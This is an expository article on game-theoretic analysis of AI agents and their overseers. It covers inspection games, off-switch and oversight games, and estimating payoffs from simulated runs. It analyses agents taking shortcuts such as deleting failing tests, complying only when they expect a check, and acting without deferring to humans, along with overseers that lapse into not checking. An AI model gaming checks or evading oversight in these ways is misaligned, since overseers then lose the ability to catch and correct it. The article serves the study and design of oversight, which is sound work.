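# Estimating the real game between deployed AI agents and their overseers from simulation data

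## The game between an agent and its overseer

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Developers and users seldom leave an agent unsupervised. A person may have to approve risky steps, a second model may read the agent's output, or a company may audit a sample of the finished work. Many of these arrangements depend on the claim that the agent will defer to a human, or follow the rules, because the arrangement makes every other option worse for it. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, provides the vocabulary for such claims about incentives.

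Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a way to test them. An analyst runs a simulation of the parties many times, records how each party scored, and estimates the game's payoffs from the records instead of assuming them. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2025) identify William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, on bidding in supply chains, as the earliest explicit case. Walsh then joined a group at IBM, and their 2002 paper, on pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, was the first to argue openly for seeking equilibria in games estimated from simulation. Wellman (2006) later presented the approach as a general methodology in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*.

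### An inspection game

One small example, an inspection game, can illustrate all the basic concepts. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces this type of model to the arms control problems of the 1960s. Later authors applied it to auditing and environmental monitoring.

The game has two *players*, an agent and its overseer. The agent receives a task and either complies with the rules or takes a shortcut, for instance by deleting a failing test instead of repairing the code. The overseer decides whether to check the work, and must decide without knowing what the agent did. A *payoff* is a number that records how good an outcome is for a player:

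| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | agent 0, overseer −1 | agent 0, overseer 0 |
| **Agent takes the shortcut** | agent −9, overseer −1 | agent +1, overseer −50 |

A check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1. If the agent has taken a shortcut, the check always finds it and prevents the damage, which would otherwise lower the overseer's payoff by 50. These numbers are invented, and most of what follows depends only on their order.

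The overseer's payoffs could be money, but it is less obvious what an agent's payoffs are. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a minimal definition, in which an agent has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. This definition no longer applies once training stops, so the analyst has to choose another measure, such as the agent's score on the task.

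A *strategy* is a complete rule for acting. For a language-model agent, it is usually a model together with its prompt and settings. Here each player has two pure strategies and can also play a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each. An overseer who checks a random 20% of tasks is playing a mixed strategy. A *profile* is one strategy for each player. A player's *best response* is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy.

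Best responses in this game take two lines of arithmetic. If the overseer checks a fraction c of tasks, the agent's expected payoff from a shortcut is

(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−9) = 1 − 10c.

The agent gets 0 from complying whatever the overseer does, so it does better by complying once c exceeds 10%. If the agent takes the shortcut on a fraction s of tasks, an overseer who never checks loses 50s per task on average, while one who checks loses exactly 1. The overseer therefore does better by checking once s exceeds 2%.

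### Why full compliance is not an equilibrium

A *deviation* is a change of strategy by one player while the other's strategy stays fixed. The *regret* of a profile is the most that either player could gain by deviating from it. A profile with zero regret is a *Nash equilibrium*, and one with regret at most epsilon is an *epsilon-equilibrium*.

None of the four cells in the table is a Nash equilibrium. If the agent always complies, the overseer does best by never checking. But if the overseer never checks, the agent does best by taking every shortcut. The overseer then does best by checking everything, which makes the agent comply again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, at the two thresholds, where the overseer checks 10% of tasks and the agent takes the shortcut on 2% of them. At those rates each player is indifferent between its options, so neither can gain by changing. The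 agent's expected payoff is 0 and the overseer's is −1. Of that loss, 0.1 comes from checking and 0.9 from the 1.8% of tasks on which a shortcut goes unchecked.

Both players would do at least as well as they do in equilibrium if the agent complied and the overseer never checked. *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) describes the same feature in a game between an employer and an employee. Their combined payoff is highest when the employee works and the employer doesn't inspect, but in the only equilibrium the employee sometimes shirks and the employer sometimes inspects.

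The agent's payoffs alone determine the equilibrium check rate, and the overseer's payoffs alone determine the equilibrium shortcut rate. A heavier penalty for the agent therefore reduces checking in equilibrium but doesn't reduce shortcuts. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) made this point against much writing on crime and regulation. For example, if the scheme's designers roughly double the penalty for a caught shortcut, from −9 to −19, the check rate that leaves the agent indifferent falls from 10% to 5%. The shortcut rate stays at 2% because the overseer's payoffs have not changed.

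That result holds only if the penalty doesn't change the overseer's payoffs. If the overseer collected the agent's 9 as a fine, checking would be worthwhile at a shortcut rate of just one in 59 (about 1.7%), and shortcuts would become slightly rarer. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied an inspection game in which the standard analysis does predict that fines deter, and found in an experiment that they did. Whether a penalty works therefore depends on details of the overseer's payoffs that a designer thinking only about the agent may leave out.

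Suppose designers announce a scheme with the slogan "always comply, check 20%", meaning that the overseer will check a fifth of all tasks and the agent will do best by complying. We can test the claim about the agent with the *incentive margin*, which is the agent's payoff from the claimed behaviour minus its payoff from the best alternative. At a 20% check rate, complying yields 0 and a shortcut yields 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, so the margin is 0 − (−1) = 1.0. Because the margin is positive, the claim about the agent holds.

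Perfect compliance with continued checking is not an exact equilibrium of the whole game. The checks never find anything, so the overseer would gain 0.2 per task by stopping. The profile is therefore a 0.2-equilibrium, and all of the regret is the overseer's. A regret of 0.2 is small, but it measures only the gain from the first deviation. Once the overseer stops checking, the agent gains 1 per task by taking shortcuts, and the overseer loses 50.

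Agarwal and colleagues analyse a closely related game, in which one language model (the solver) writes code and another (the auditor) decides whether to challenge it. In their model too, good behaviour without auditing is an equilibrium only if misbehaviour brings the solver no extra gain. They also trained such a pair, each with 7 billion parameters, under a fixed table of rewards. Partway through training, the auditor was declining to challenge the code 99.7% of the time. They attribute this to the rewards giving the auditor too little reason to keep inspecting once correct solutions became common.

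The collapse is real, but it matches the theory imperfectly. About 60% of the solver's samples on held-out problems were still wrong attempts at the end of that run, so the auditor was far from facing perfect compliance. The reward table penalized the auditor by 2 for a malformed test and by nothing for staying silent about a faulty program, which probably explains much of its silence. Although this was only one training run, it shows that an overseer with its own payoffs can stop overseeing, and that a designer can cause this by setting those payoffs carelessly.

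### Commitment

The scheme "always comply, check 20%" can still work if the overseer has *commitment*, the ability to keep to an announced checking rule even when it would benefit from breaking it. Maschler's *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (1966) analysed an inspector who can announce a mixed strategy in advance. Avenhaus and colleagues call this inspector leadership.

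Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general result for two-by-two games of this kind. With the numbers above, the overseer's payoff is −1 without commitment and −0.1 with a commitment to the same 10% check rate. The payoff improves because the agent now complies throughout, so only the checks reduce it. In the equilibrium without commitment, the overseer has reason to check only because the agent takes shortcuts 2% of the time. A committed overseer checks even if the agent never takes shortcuts.

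At a check rate of exactly 10%, the agent is indifferent, so von Stengel has to argue that it will comply, because otherwise the overseer could secure compliance by checking slightly more often. A cautious designer would not want to rely on an indifferent agent complying. The agent's margin in favor of complying at check rate c is 10c − 1, so each further percentage point of checking lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.01 per task and adds 0.1 to the margin. Going from 10% to 20% doubles the overseer's loss from checking to 0.2 per task, still a fifth of what it loses in equilibrium. A higher penalty also deters the agent again. With the check rate held at 20%, raising the penalty from 9 to 19 increases the margin from 1.0 to 3.0.

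A check rate counts as "announced" only if the agent knows it, or has at least adapted to it, and the overseer cannot drift away from it. Von Stengel suggests a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose probabilities the other side can verify. The software equivalent is a random number generator that selects tasks for review and that no reviewer can switch off. This commits the overseer to selecting a fifth of the tasks, but if a person does the reviewing, it does not commit that person to reading them.

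### Five games and the gaps between them

The discussion so far has covered one game with stipulated payoffs. Anyone who wants to test an oversight scheme has to deal with five games, and much confusion comes from treating a result about one as a result about another.

| Game | What it contains | Error that separates it from the game above |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed game | the players, options and payoffs that the designers say the scheme creates | |
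| Deployed game | the players, options and payoffs that exist when the scheme is in use | design error |
| Simulated game | the game defined by the simulator, with every strategy the simulator allows | simulation error |
| Restricted game | the simulated game limited to the strategies the analyst has included | omission error |
| Empirical game | the estimate of the restricted game from a finite number of runs | sampling error |

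An audit is meant to detect *design error*, the difference between the scheme on paper and the scheme in use. A claimed game is nearly always a simplified model. In *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013) studied whether computers on a network would choose to follow a routing protocol. They observe that even good models of this sort leave open whether their conclusions hold in richer settings. Such models tend to omit human attention, for example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers who had to approve a coding agent's commands blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. In the inspection game, a drop in the check rate from 17% to 5% would take the agent's margin from +0.7 to −0.5.

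*Simulation error* arises because the simulator is itself a model. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald stress this point, and they call the real situation that the analyst cares about the underlying game. For an oversight scheme, this is the deployed game. Suppose every check in the simulator catches a shortcut, but a check in deployment catches only 40% of them and the agent keeps its gain on the rest. At a 20% check rate, the margin is 1.0 in simulation but −0.2 in deployment, so the claim is false.

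The analyst then has to choose which strategies to try, since nobody can try every prompt and every model. Leaving out a strategy that matters causes *omission error*. If the analyst tries only "always comply" and "always take the shortcut", the margin at a 20% check rate is 1.0. But some feature of the task may reveal when a check is coming. An agent that complied on those tasks and took the shortcut on the other 80% would earn 0.8 per task, against 0 for always complying, and the margin would be −0.8. The simulator may allow this strategy even if the analyst never thought of it.

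*Sampling error* comes from the finite number of *rollouts*, which are single simulated runs of agent and overseer from start to scored outcome. If an analyst simulates the shortcut ten times at a 20% check rate, there is an 11% chance that none of the ten runs is checked. The shortcut then appears to pay +1 every time, although its true expected payoff is −1.

The empirical margin therefore differs from the deployed margin by the sum of the last three errors. Sampling error and simulation error can push the estimate in either direction. Leaving out some of an agent's strategies can only make the scheme look better than it is, because adding alternatives never makes the best one worse. More rollouts reduce only the sampling error.

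## What oversight schemes claim about incentives

The slogan "always comply, check 20%" is easy to test because it includes numbers. Most published arguments for oversight have no numbers and derive good behaviour from general assumptions, for instance that the agent is unsure what its overseer wants, or that the two have a common interest. To test such an argument on simulated runs, an analyst must first restate it as an inequality between payoffs that the runs could contradict.

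### Deferring under uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that is considering one action and a human who can switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but its payoff is by design the human's payoff. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

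Suppose U is +3 or −1 with equal chance. Acting at once yields an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. If the robot waits and the human never errs, the action goes ahead only when U is +3, so waiting yields an average of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The incentive margin for deferring is 0.5, the expected loss that the human prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human never errs, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision carries information about U, and free information cannot lower the expected payoff of a player who uses it well.

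Real overseers make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, whichever kind of action it is, waiting yields

0.5 × 3(1 − e) + 0.5 × (−1)e = 1.5 − 2e.

The robot therefore gains from deferring only if e is below 25%. The error rate it can tolerate falls as it becomes more confident that the action is good. If it gives the good outcome a probability p of at least one quarter, the margin is 1 − p − e(1 + 2p). At p = 90%, the human's error rate has to stay below about 3.6%. A robot that is certain the action is good does better by acting at once if the human errs at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, who shouldn't be offered an off switch. Designers also can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*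 that a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to wait but is too inefficient to be useful.

A single error rate can mislead because blocking the good action forgoes 3, while approving the bad one loses only 1. If the human approves a fraction f of bad actions and blocks a fraction g of good ones, the margin in favor of deferring is 0.5(1 − f) − 1.5g. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake. One setting of their formula gives f = 38% and g = 18%. The average error rate is then 28%, above the 25% threshold, but deferring is still better by about 0.04. An analyst testing the claim has to record both rates.

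The argument depends most on the assumption that the robot's payoff is the human's payoff. Suppose instead that an agent scores 1 whenever its action goes ahead, good or bad. Acting then yields 1 and waiting for a perfectly accurate human yields 0.5, so the margin is −0.5. A careless overseer who approved everything would raise the margin to zero. A test of the claim therefore has to use the agent's own payoffs, because showing that the human benefits from deference isn't enough.

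### Private information

The robot in the Off-Switch Game knows nothing that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an agent has obtained some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Both players receive the payoff below if the code runs, and 0 if it doesn't:

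| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human can base her decision only on her version. The code yields −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff over all cases is then 1. The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern, which yields (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. Always deferring therefore lowers the average payoff by 0.75, even though the human makes no mistake given what she knows and both players want the same thing.

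This is a good example of omission error. Always acting without asking yields only 0.5, so an audit that compared only "always wait" with "always act" would give a margin of +0.5. The margin against the best alternative is −0.75, but to find that alternative, the analyst has to include strategies that depend on what the agent alone can see.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. If she knows less than that, giving her more information doesn't always make the agent defer more. In a variant with three software versions, the agent always defers when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best joint plan has the agent run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

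Letting the agent report everything it has observed makes full deference optimal again. In the table above, a one-word message ("legacy" or "modern") would raise the payoff from always waiting to 2. But Garber and colleagues construct games with limited channels in which one extra available message takes the agent from always deferring to almost never deferring. A designer who gives the overseer more information therefore has to measure the margin again.

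### A shared potential

These games cover one decision. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, a paper that appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, extend the idea to tasks with many steps. At each step an already trained agent proposes an action. The AI player chooses whether to *play* or *ask*, and at the same moment the human chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*:

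| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | the action goes ahead | the action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | the action goes ahead | the human may replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human can't stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this deliberately, to isolate the agent's incentive to defer.

A player's *value* is its expected total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts with weight γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. A *potential game* is a game in which one shared function records every player's gain from any deviation. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define the version for games with many steps. When one player changes its policy (its rule for choosing in each state) and the other doesn't, the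 change in that player's value must equal the change in a shared function Φ. Each value then splits into two parts:

AI's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = Φ + D, where D depends only on the AI's policy.

Overman and Bayati add the *ask-burden assumption*, that D does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in some state. Under this assumption, their local alignment theorem states that if such a switch does not lower the AI's value, it does not lower the human's value either. Because the human's policy stays the same, the change in the AI's value equals the change in Φ, so Φ does not fall. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in D, and since neither change is negative, the human's value does not fall.

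The ask-burden assumption is stronger than its name suggests. When the AI switches from asking to playing, the change in D is the human's gain minus the AI's gain, so the assumption requires the human to gain at least as much as the AI. If that holds, the conclusion follows immediately, with or without a potential. With a potential, the difference between the two gains is also the same for every policy the human might follow, so an analyst could measure it against one overseer and apply it to others. An analyst could refute the theorem by finding one state in which playing instead of asking raises the AI's value and lowers the human's.

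The human and the AI are unlikely to have exactly the same interests in practice, so Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result. Suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step. Over the whole task, the private part adds or subtracts at most κ/(1 − γ). The proof compares two players under two policies, so this error can occur up to four times, and the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from a switch that benefits the AI. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40, while a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100, so even a small private interest can make the guarantee nearly useless in a long task.

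### The four-cell test

In a one-shot game with two options for each player, four cells of payoffs are enough to check for a potential. Let a11, a12, a21 and a22 be the agent's payoffs, with the row first and the column second, and let b11 to b22 be the overseer's. Suppose the players move from the top left cell to the bottom right. If the agent moves first, the potential changes by (a21 − a11) + (b22 − b21). If the overseer moves first, it changes by (b12 − b11) + (a22 − a12). Both routes end in the same cell, so the totals must be equal, which rearranges to

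a11 − a12 − a21 + a22 = b11 − b12 − b21 + b22.

Each side of the equation is a player's *interaction contrast*, and the game has a potential exactly when the two contrasts are equal. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) gives the general condition that, for any two players and any two options of each, the order of moves must not matter. If the agent has m strategies and the overseer has n, checking (m − 1)(n − 1) of these two-by-two squares is enough, which is 36 for ten agent strategies and five overseer strategies.

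The inspection game fails this test. With the shortcut in the first row and checking in the first column, the agent's contrast is −9 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −10 and the overseer's is −1 + 50 + 1 + 0 = 50. The gap of 60 is also the sum of the gains around the game's cycle. The agent gains 1 by starting to take shortcuts, the overseer gains 49 by starting to check, the agent gains 9 by complying again, and the overseer gains 1 by stopping. This returns the players to where they began, so a function that rose by each player's gain would need two values 60 apart at the same point, which is impossible.

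A payoff reduction that depends only on a player's own choice cancels out of the contrast, so lowering the overseer's payoff from checking by a fixed amount would leave its contrast at 50. The game fails because the players have different stakes in an unchecked shortcut.

The same test reveals a problem in Overman and Bayati's "strict shutdown" protocol, where the human can respond to a request only by trusting the agent or shutting it down, and each request lowers the human's reward. They present the protocol as a potential game in which the players' rewards differ. But in a one-shot version, each player's contrast is the negative of the action's value to that player, so the contrasts match only if both value the action equally. Their formula for the change in D also contains the probability that the human oversees, even though D is not supposed to depend on that probability.

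The alignment conclusion still holds here because of a separate assumption that the human values the action at least as highly as the AI does. That assumption excludes the case an overseer worries about most, in which the agent gains 1 from a shortcut and the overseer loses 50.

For tasks with many steps, the payoffs in the test have to be long-run values of whole strategies. Leonardos and colleagues show that a game can have no potential even when every state passes the test on its immediate rewards, because choices also affect which state comes next. Estimated contrasts will also rarely match exactly. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) offers a graded alternative. It splits the players' gains from deviating into two parts, one that a potential can account for and a cyclical remainder, and so measures how close a game comes to having a potential.

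### Experiments with designed rewards

Overman and Bayati's first experiment, Lavaland, takes place on a 10-by-12 grid. An AI agent learned an efficient route to a goal before the experimenters put lava across it in three places. When the AI asked and the human oversaw, the system took a random action that avoided the lava. The two players learned separately but received the same reward: −50 for entering lava, −0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and −0.05 for each step. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, and the intervention rate fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

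In a variant, asking reduced only the AI's payoff (by 0.05) and overseeing reduced only the human's (by 0.5). The AI learned to ask at about 40% of steps and the human to oversee at about 32%, again without violations. Overman and Bayati connect this result to their weaker bound, with κ = 0.5. But at γ = 0.99, that bound allows the human to lose 200, equal to four steps into lava, so it can't explain why the players did so well.

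The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an assistant operates tools such as email, smart locks and trading accounts. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a small graph of states with risks and payoffs, usually with two or three points where the user's instructions were too vague to follow safely. Two separately trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human. They trained on 114 scenarios, and over ten runs their average reward on the other 30 rose from about −20 to +8.4. The AI asked at 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7%.

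These results are good evidence that separate learners can find a sensible division of labour when the rewards favour one, but they provide little evidence about whether a deployed agent and a real overseer have such rewards. In the summary that accompanies the conference version of *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati say they designed the rewards to produce cooperation. In both main experiments the players shared one reward, so their contrasts were equal by construction and no run could have failed the four-cell test. Overman and Bayati also prompted both language models to be cautious when a task was risky or unclear, and at risky states both models started at around 85%. They leave tests with human overseers to future work.

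Even a shared reward doesn't rule out a bad equilibrium. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to let party guests into her home from 8 PM but gives no end time. If the agent sets the duration without oversight, there is a 75% chance of a penalty of 40, followed by a reward of 30 for finishing. Asking and overseeing cost 3 each and together lead to a final reward of at least 27. Taking the lower figure, both players' expected payoff from this point on is:

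| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | 0 | −3 |
| **AI asks** | −3 | 21 |

Asking and overseeing form an equilibrium, but so do playing and trusting, because either player would lose 3 by changing alone. The AI does better by asking only if the human oversees with a probability above one in nine. The language models started far above that threshold, but the paid testers who blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session would have been below it. Overman and Bayati prove that the safe policy with the least oversight is stable, but only against changes that keep it safe, so their proof doesn't rule out the second equilibrium. Testing the claim that the agent does best by asking therefore requires the overseer's real rate of oversight as well as the payoffs.

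### Deterrence by committed checking

Committed checking works in the inspection game, even though the game fails the four-cell test. Deterrence can work without common interest if penalties and check rates make misconduct unprofitable. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning AI oversight with *Stackelberg security games*, which also cover where to check. In these games, a defender with limited resources commits to a random pattern of protection over several targets, and an attacker observes the pattern and picks a target. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used such models to plan patrols.

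Kim and colleagues would use them to audit training feedback, to divide reviewers among subject areas and to assign models to tasks. Their attackers are mainly people and institutions, such as annotators who corrupt feedback, though an attacker can also represent a worst-case failure of the model.

In the standard model the attacker must attack something. If we let it comply instead, for a payoff of 0, deterrence requires that on every type of task

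(1 − c) × gain − c × penalty < 0,

where c is the check rate for that type. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are routine, with a gain of 1 from a shortcut, and half are valuable, with a gain of 3. The penalty is 9 on both. Checking 20% of everything makes a shortcut worth −1 on routine tasks but +0.6 on valuable ones. Checking 12% of routine tasks and 28% of valuable ones takes the same number of checks and brings the figures to −0.2 and −0.36, so the agent does best by complying everywhere. An audit that looked only at averages could miss the flaw in the uniform scheme. Always taking the shortcut yields −0.2 per task there, but taking it only on valuable tasks yields +0.3.

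Kim and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely observe a defender's whole strategy. They call it conservative to assume an informed attacker, because a policy that withstands one will probably withstand a less informed one. This assumption is reasonable when the aim is to limit damage, but deterrence can fail because the agent knows too little. In the inspection game, an agent that believes the check rate is 5% will take shortcuts even if the real rate is 20%.

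Kim and colleagues report no experiments. They name finding the payoffs as one of the main obstacles, because in a real system someone has to estimate how much harm each attack would do, and the answer may change as models and attackers adapt.

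## Building a payoff matrix from simulated runs

The Off-Switch Game, the Oversight Game and the security games all use payoffs chosen by the modeler, while an empirical game uses payoffs estimated from simulated runs.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) did not rely on logs from deployed agents to study AI agents that trade and bargain. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, they explain that such logs are scarce and mostly private, seldom include anyone's payoffs, and record only the combination of models and rules that actually occurred. Calculating an incentive margin also requires the payoff from the option the agent did not take, which a simulator can supply on demand.

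### From runs to a table

The analyst first decides which strategies to include. For an oversight scheme, these could be one model under three different prompts and three checking rules for the overseer, which makes nine profiles. The simulator runs each profile many times on a random selection of tasks and scores both players at the end of every rollout. The estimate of player i's payoff in profile s is the average over the N rollouts of that profile:

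estimated payoff of i in s = (sum of i's scores in the N rollouts of s) / N.

Wellman and colleagues call this *direct estimation*. The averages go into a payoff matrix, where each cell corresponds to one profile and contains each player's average payoff. There is no need to simulate mixed strategies separately at this stage, because their expected payoffs are weighted averages of the payoffs in the cells.

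The next step is to solve the estimated game. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium. For other two-player games, programs such as Gambit, which Shapira and colleagues used, can list the equilibria. Many studies use *replicator dynamics*, a procedure that starts from a mixture of strategies and repeatedly increases the share of those that earn more than average. It does not always converge. In the inspection game, for instance, it would circle the mixed equilibrium without reaching it. The analyst should therefore always compute the regret of the final mixture. The analyst can then use the solution to choose what to run next, such as more rollouts for a close comparison or a profile not yet simulated.

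Wellman and colleagues demonstrate the method on an auction with three bidders and three goods, which go on sale one after another. In each round the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder's payoff is the value of the goods it wins minus what it pays for them. All the strategies work out how much the next good would add to the value of the goods already won, ignoring later rounds, and bid a fixed fraction of that amount. The fraction is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. After 10,000 simulations of every distinct profile, the average payoffs to one bidder were:

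| The two rivals bid | Bidding 0.3 earns | Bidding 0.5 earns | Bidding 0.7 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

If both rivals bid 0.3, the best reply is also 0.3, so everyone bidding 0.3 is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. Bidding 0.7 earns the least in every row, so no bidder has a reason to do it. Once we remove that column and the three rows in which a rival bids 0.7, bidding 0.3 is best in every remaining row.

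The equilibrium looks secure, since the best deviation from it loses 7.3. Its uniqueness is much less certain, because it depends on the difference between 36.9 and 36.8 in the fourth row. If the true payoffs were in the opposite order, there would be a second equilibrium in which everyone bids 0.5 and earns about 37 instead of 51.5. Whether 10,000 runs are enough to confirm a gap of 0.1 depends on how much payoffs vary between runs. The equilibrium is also at the lowest fraction in the set, so the table doesn't show whether a bidder would gain by trying 0.2.

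Three bidders with three strategies each make 3³ = 27 profiles, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only the number using each fraction matters, which leaves ten profiles to simulate. In general, n interchangeable players with |S| strategies have "n + |S| − 1 choose n" distinct profiles. A *heuristic payoff table* stores the data in this form. Each row lists how many players use each strategy and what each strategy in use earns, so ten rows hold all 18 numbers above. The same saving applies to several copies of an agent under one overseer, but not to an agent and its overseer, which aren't interchangeable. Even with this saving, ten interchangeable players with ten strategies have 92,378 distinct profiles.

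### Running fewer profiles

Checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium takes far fewer runs than filling the table. A pure profile's regret depends only on that profile and the profiles one player can reach by deviating from it. In the auction, simulating three of the ten profiles is enough to confirm that everyone bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

Many oversight claims can be tested without simulating every strategy profile. Ten agent strategies and five checking rules give 50 profiles, but if the overseer has committed to one rule, the agent's margin depends only on the ten profiles that contain it. Four more profiles, which pair the agent's strategy with each of the other rules, show whether the overseer would gain by switching. Only a claim about the whole game, such as the claim that it is a potential game, needs all 50.

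When the analyst has no candidate yet, *minimum-regret-first search* is a simple way to find one. For each profile, the algorithm keeps a lower bound on regret, which is the largest gain among the deviations simulated so far. It repeatedly takes the profile with the lowest bound and simulates one more deviation from it. In the auction, suppose the search starts with everyone bidding 0.5. The first deviation to 0.3 gains 0.1. If the search then moves the bidders to 0.3 one at a time, it confirms the equilibrium after five profiles.

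An analyst who accepted a regret of 0.1 could have stopped even earlier, after three profiles, with everyone still bidding 0.5. Low regret therefore doesn't mean the players earn nearly what they would in the exact equilibrium.

To find mixed equilibria, the analyst searches over sets of strategies. When every profile in a set has payoffs, the analyst solves the game restricted to that set and treats the solutions as candidates. The analyst then simulates deviations to strategies outside the set, rejects any candidate with a profitable deviation, and confirms a candidate only after evaluating every deviation from it.

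Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, proved how many profiles are necessary in the worst case. They assume that each query returns exact payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two players with |S| strategies each, 2|S| − 1 profiles suffice to find a 0.5-equilibrium:

1. Choose any strategy for player 1 and run it against all |S| strategies of player 2. Call player 2's best response t.
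2. Run t against player 1's other |S| − 1 strategies, and find player 1's best response to t.
3. Let player 2 play t. Let player 1 play its original strategy half the time and its best response to t the other half.

Player 1 plays a best response half the time and can lose at most 1 in the other half, so its regret is at most 0.5. Player 2's regret is also at most 0.5, because t is a best response to the strategy player 1 uses half the time.

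The inspection game shows how weak this guarantee is. Suppose the procedure starts with an agent that complies. The overseer's best response is never to check, and the agent's best response is then to take the shortcut. The procedure therefore returns a profile in which the overseer never checks and the agent takes the shortcut on half of all tasks. The overseer loses an average of 25 per task, and checking every task would improve its average payoff by 24. Its payoffs span a range of 50, so its regret is 0.48 on the scale from 0 to 1, just within the bound.

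Finding an exact equilibrium can require simulating all |S|² profiles, even when the players' interests are directly opposed. Fearnley and colleagues prove this with a game in which player 2 pays player 1 a unit if they choose the same strategy and receives a unit if they don't. In equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random. A single unobserved cell could hold a different payoff, and then the uniform mixtures would no longer be an equilibrium. With ten strategies each, the two results require 19 and 100 profiles. Real games usually have more structure, such as the auction's useless third strategy, but an analyst rarely knows it in advance.

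Another way to save runs is to predict the missing payoffs by regression, using a statistical model fitted to the profiles already simulated. Wellman and colleagues add a fourth fraction, 0.4, to the auction. Against two rivals who bid 0.3, linear interpolation predicts a payoff of (51.5 + 44.2)/2 = 47.85 for bidding 0.4, while simulation gives 50.48. Interpolation thus puts the advantage of bidding 0.3 over 0.4 at 3.65, when it is about 1. The same kind of error in an audit would overstate the agent's incentive to comply.

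Language models often give no clear basis for interpolation, since two prompts have no midpoint. Even model size can be a poor guide. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) tested ten models on five games, including Chicken, where each player either dares or yields and the worst outcome occurs when both dare. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite model dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. Interpolating between those two would have wrongly predicted that the 8-billion version never dared.

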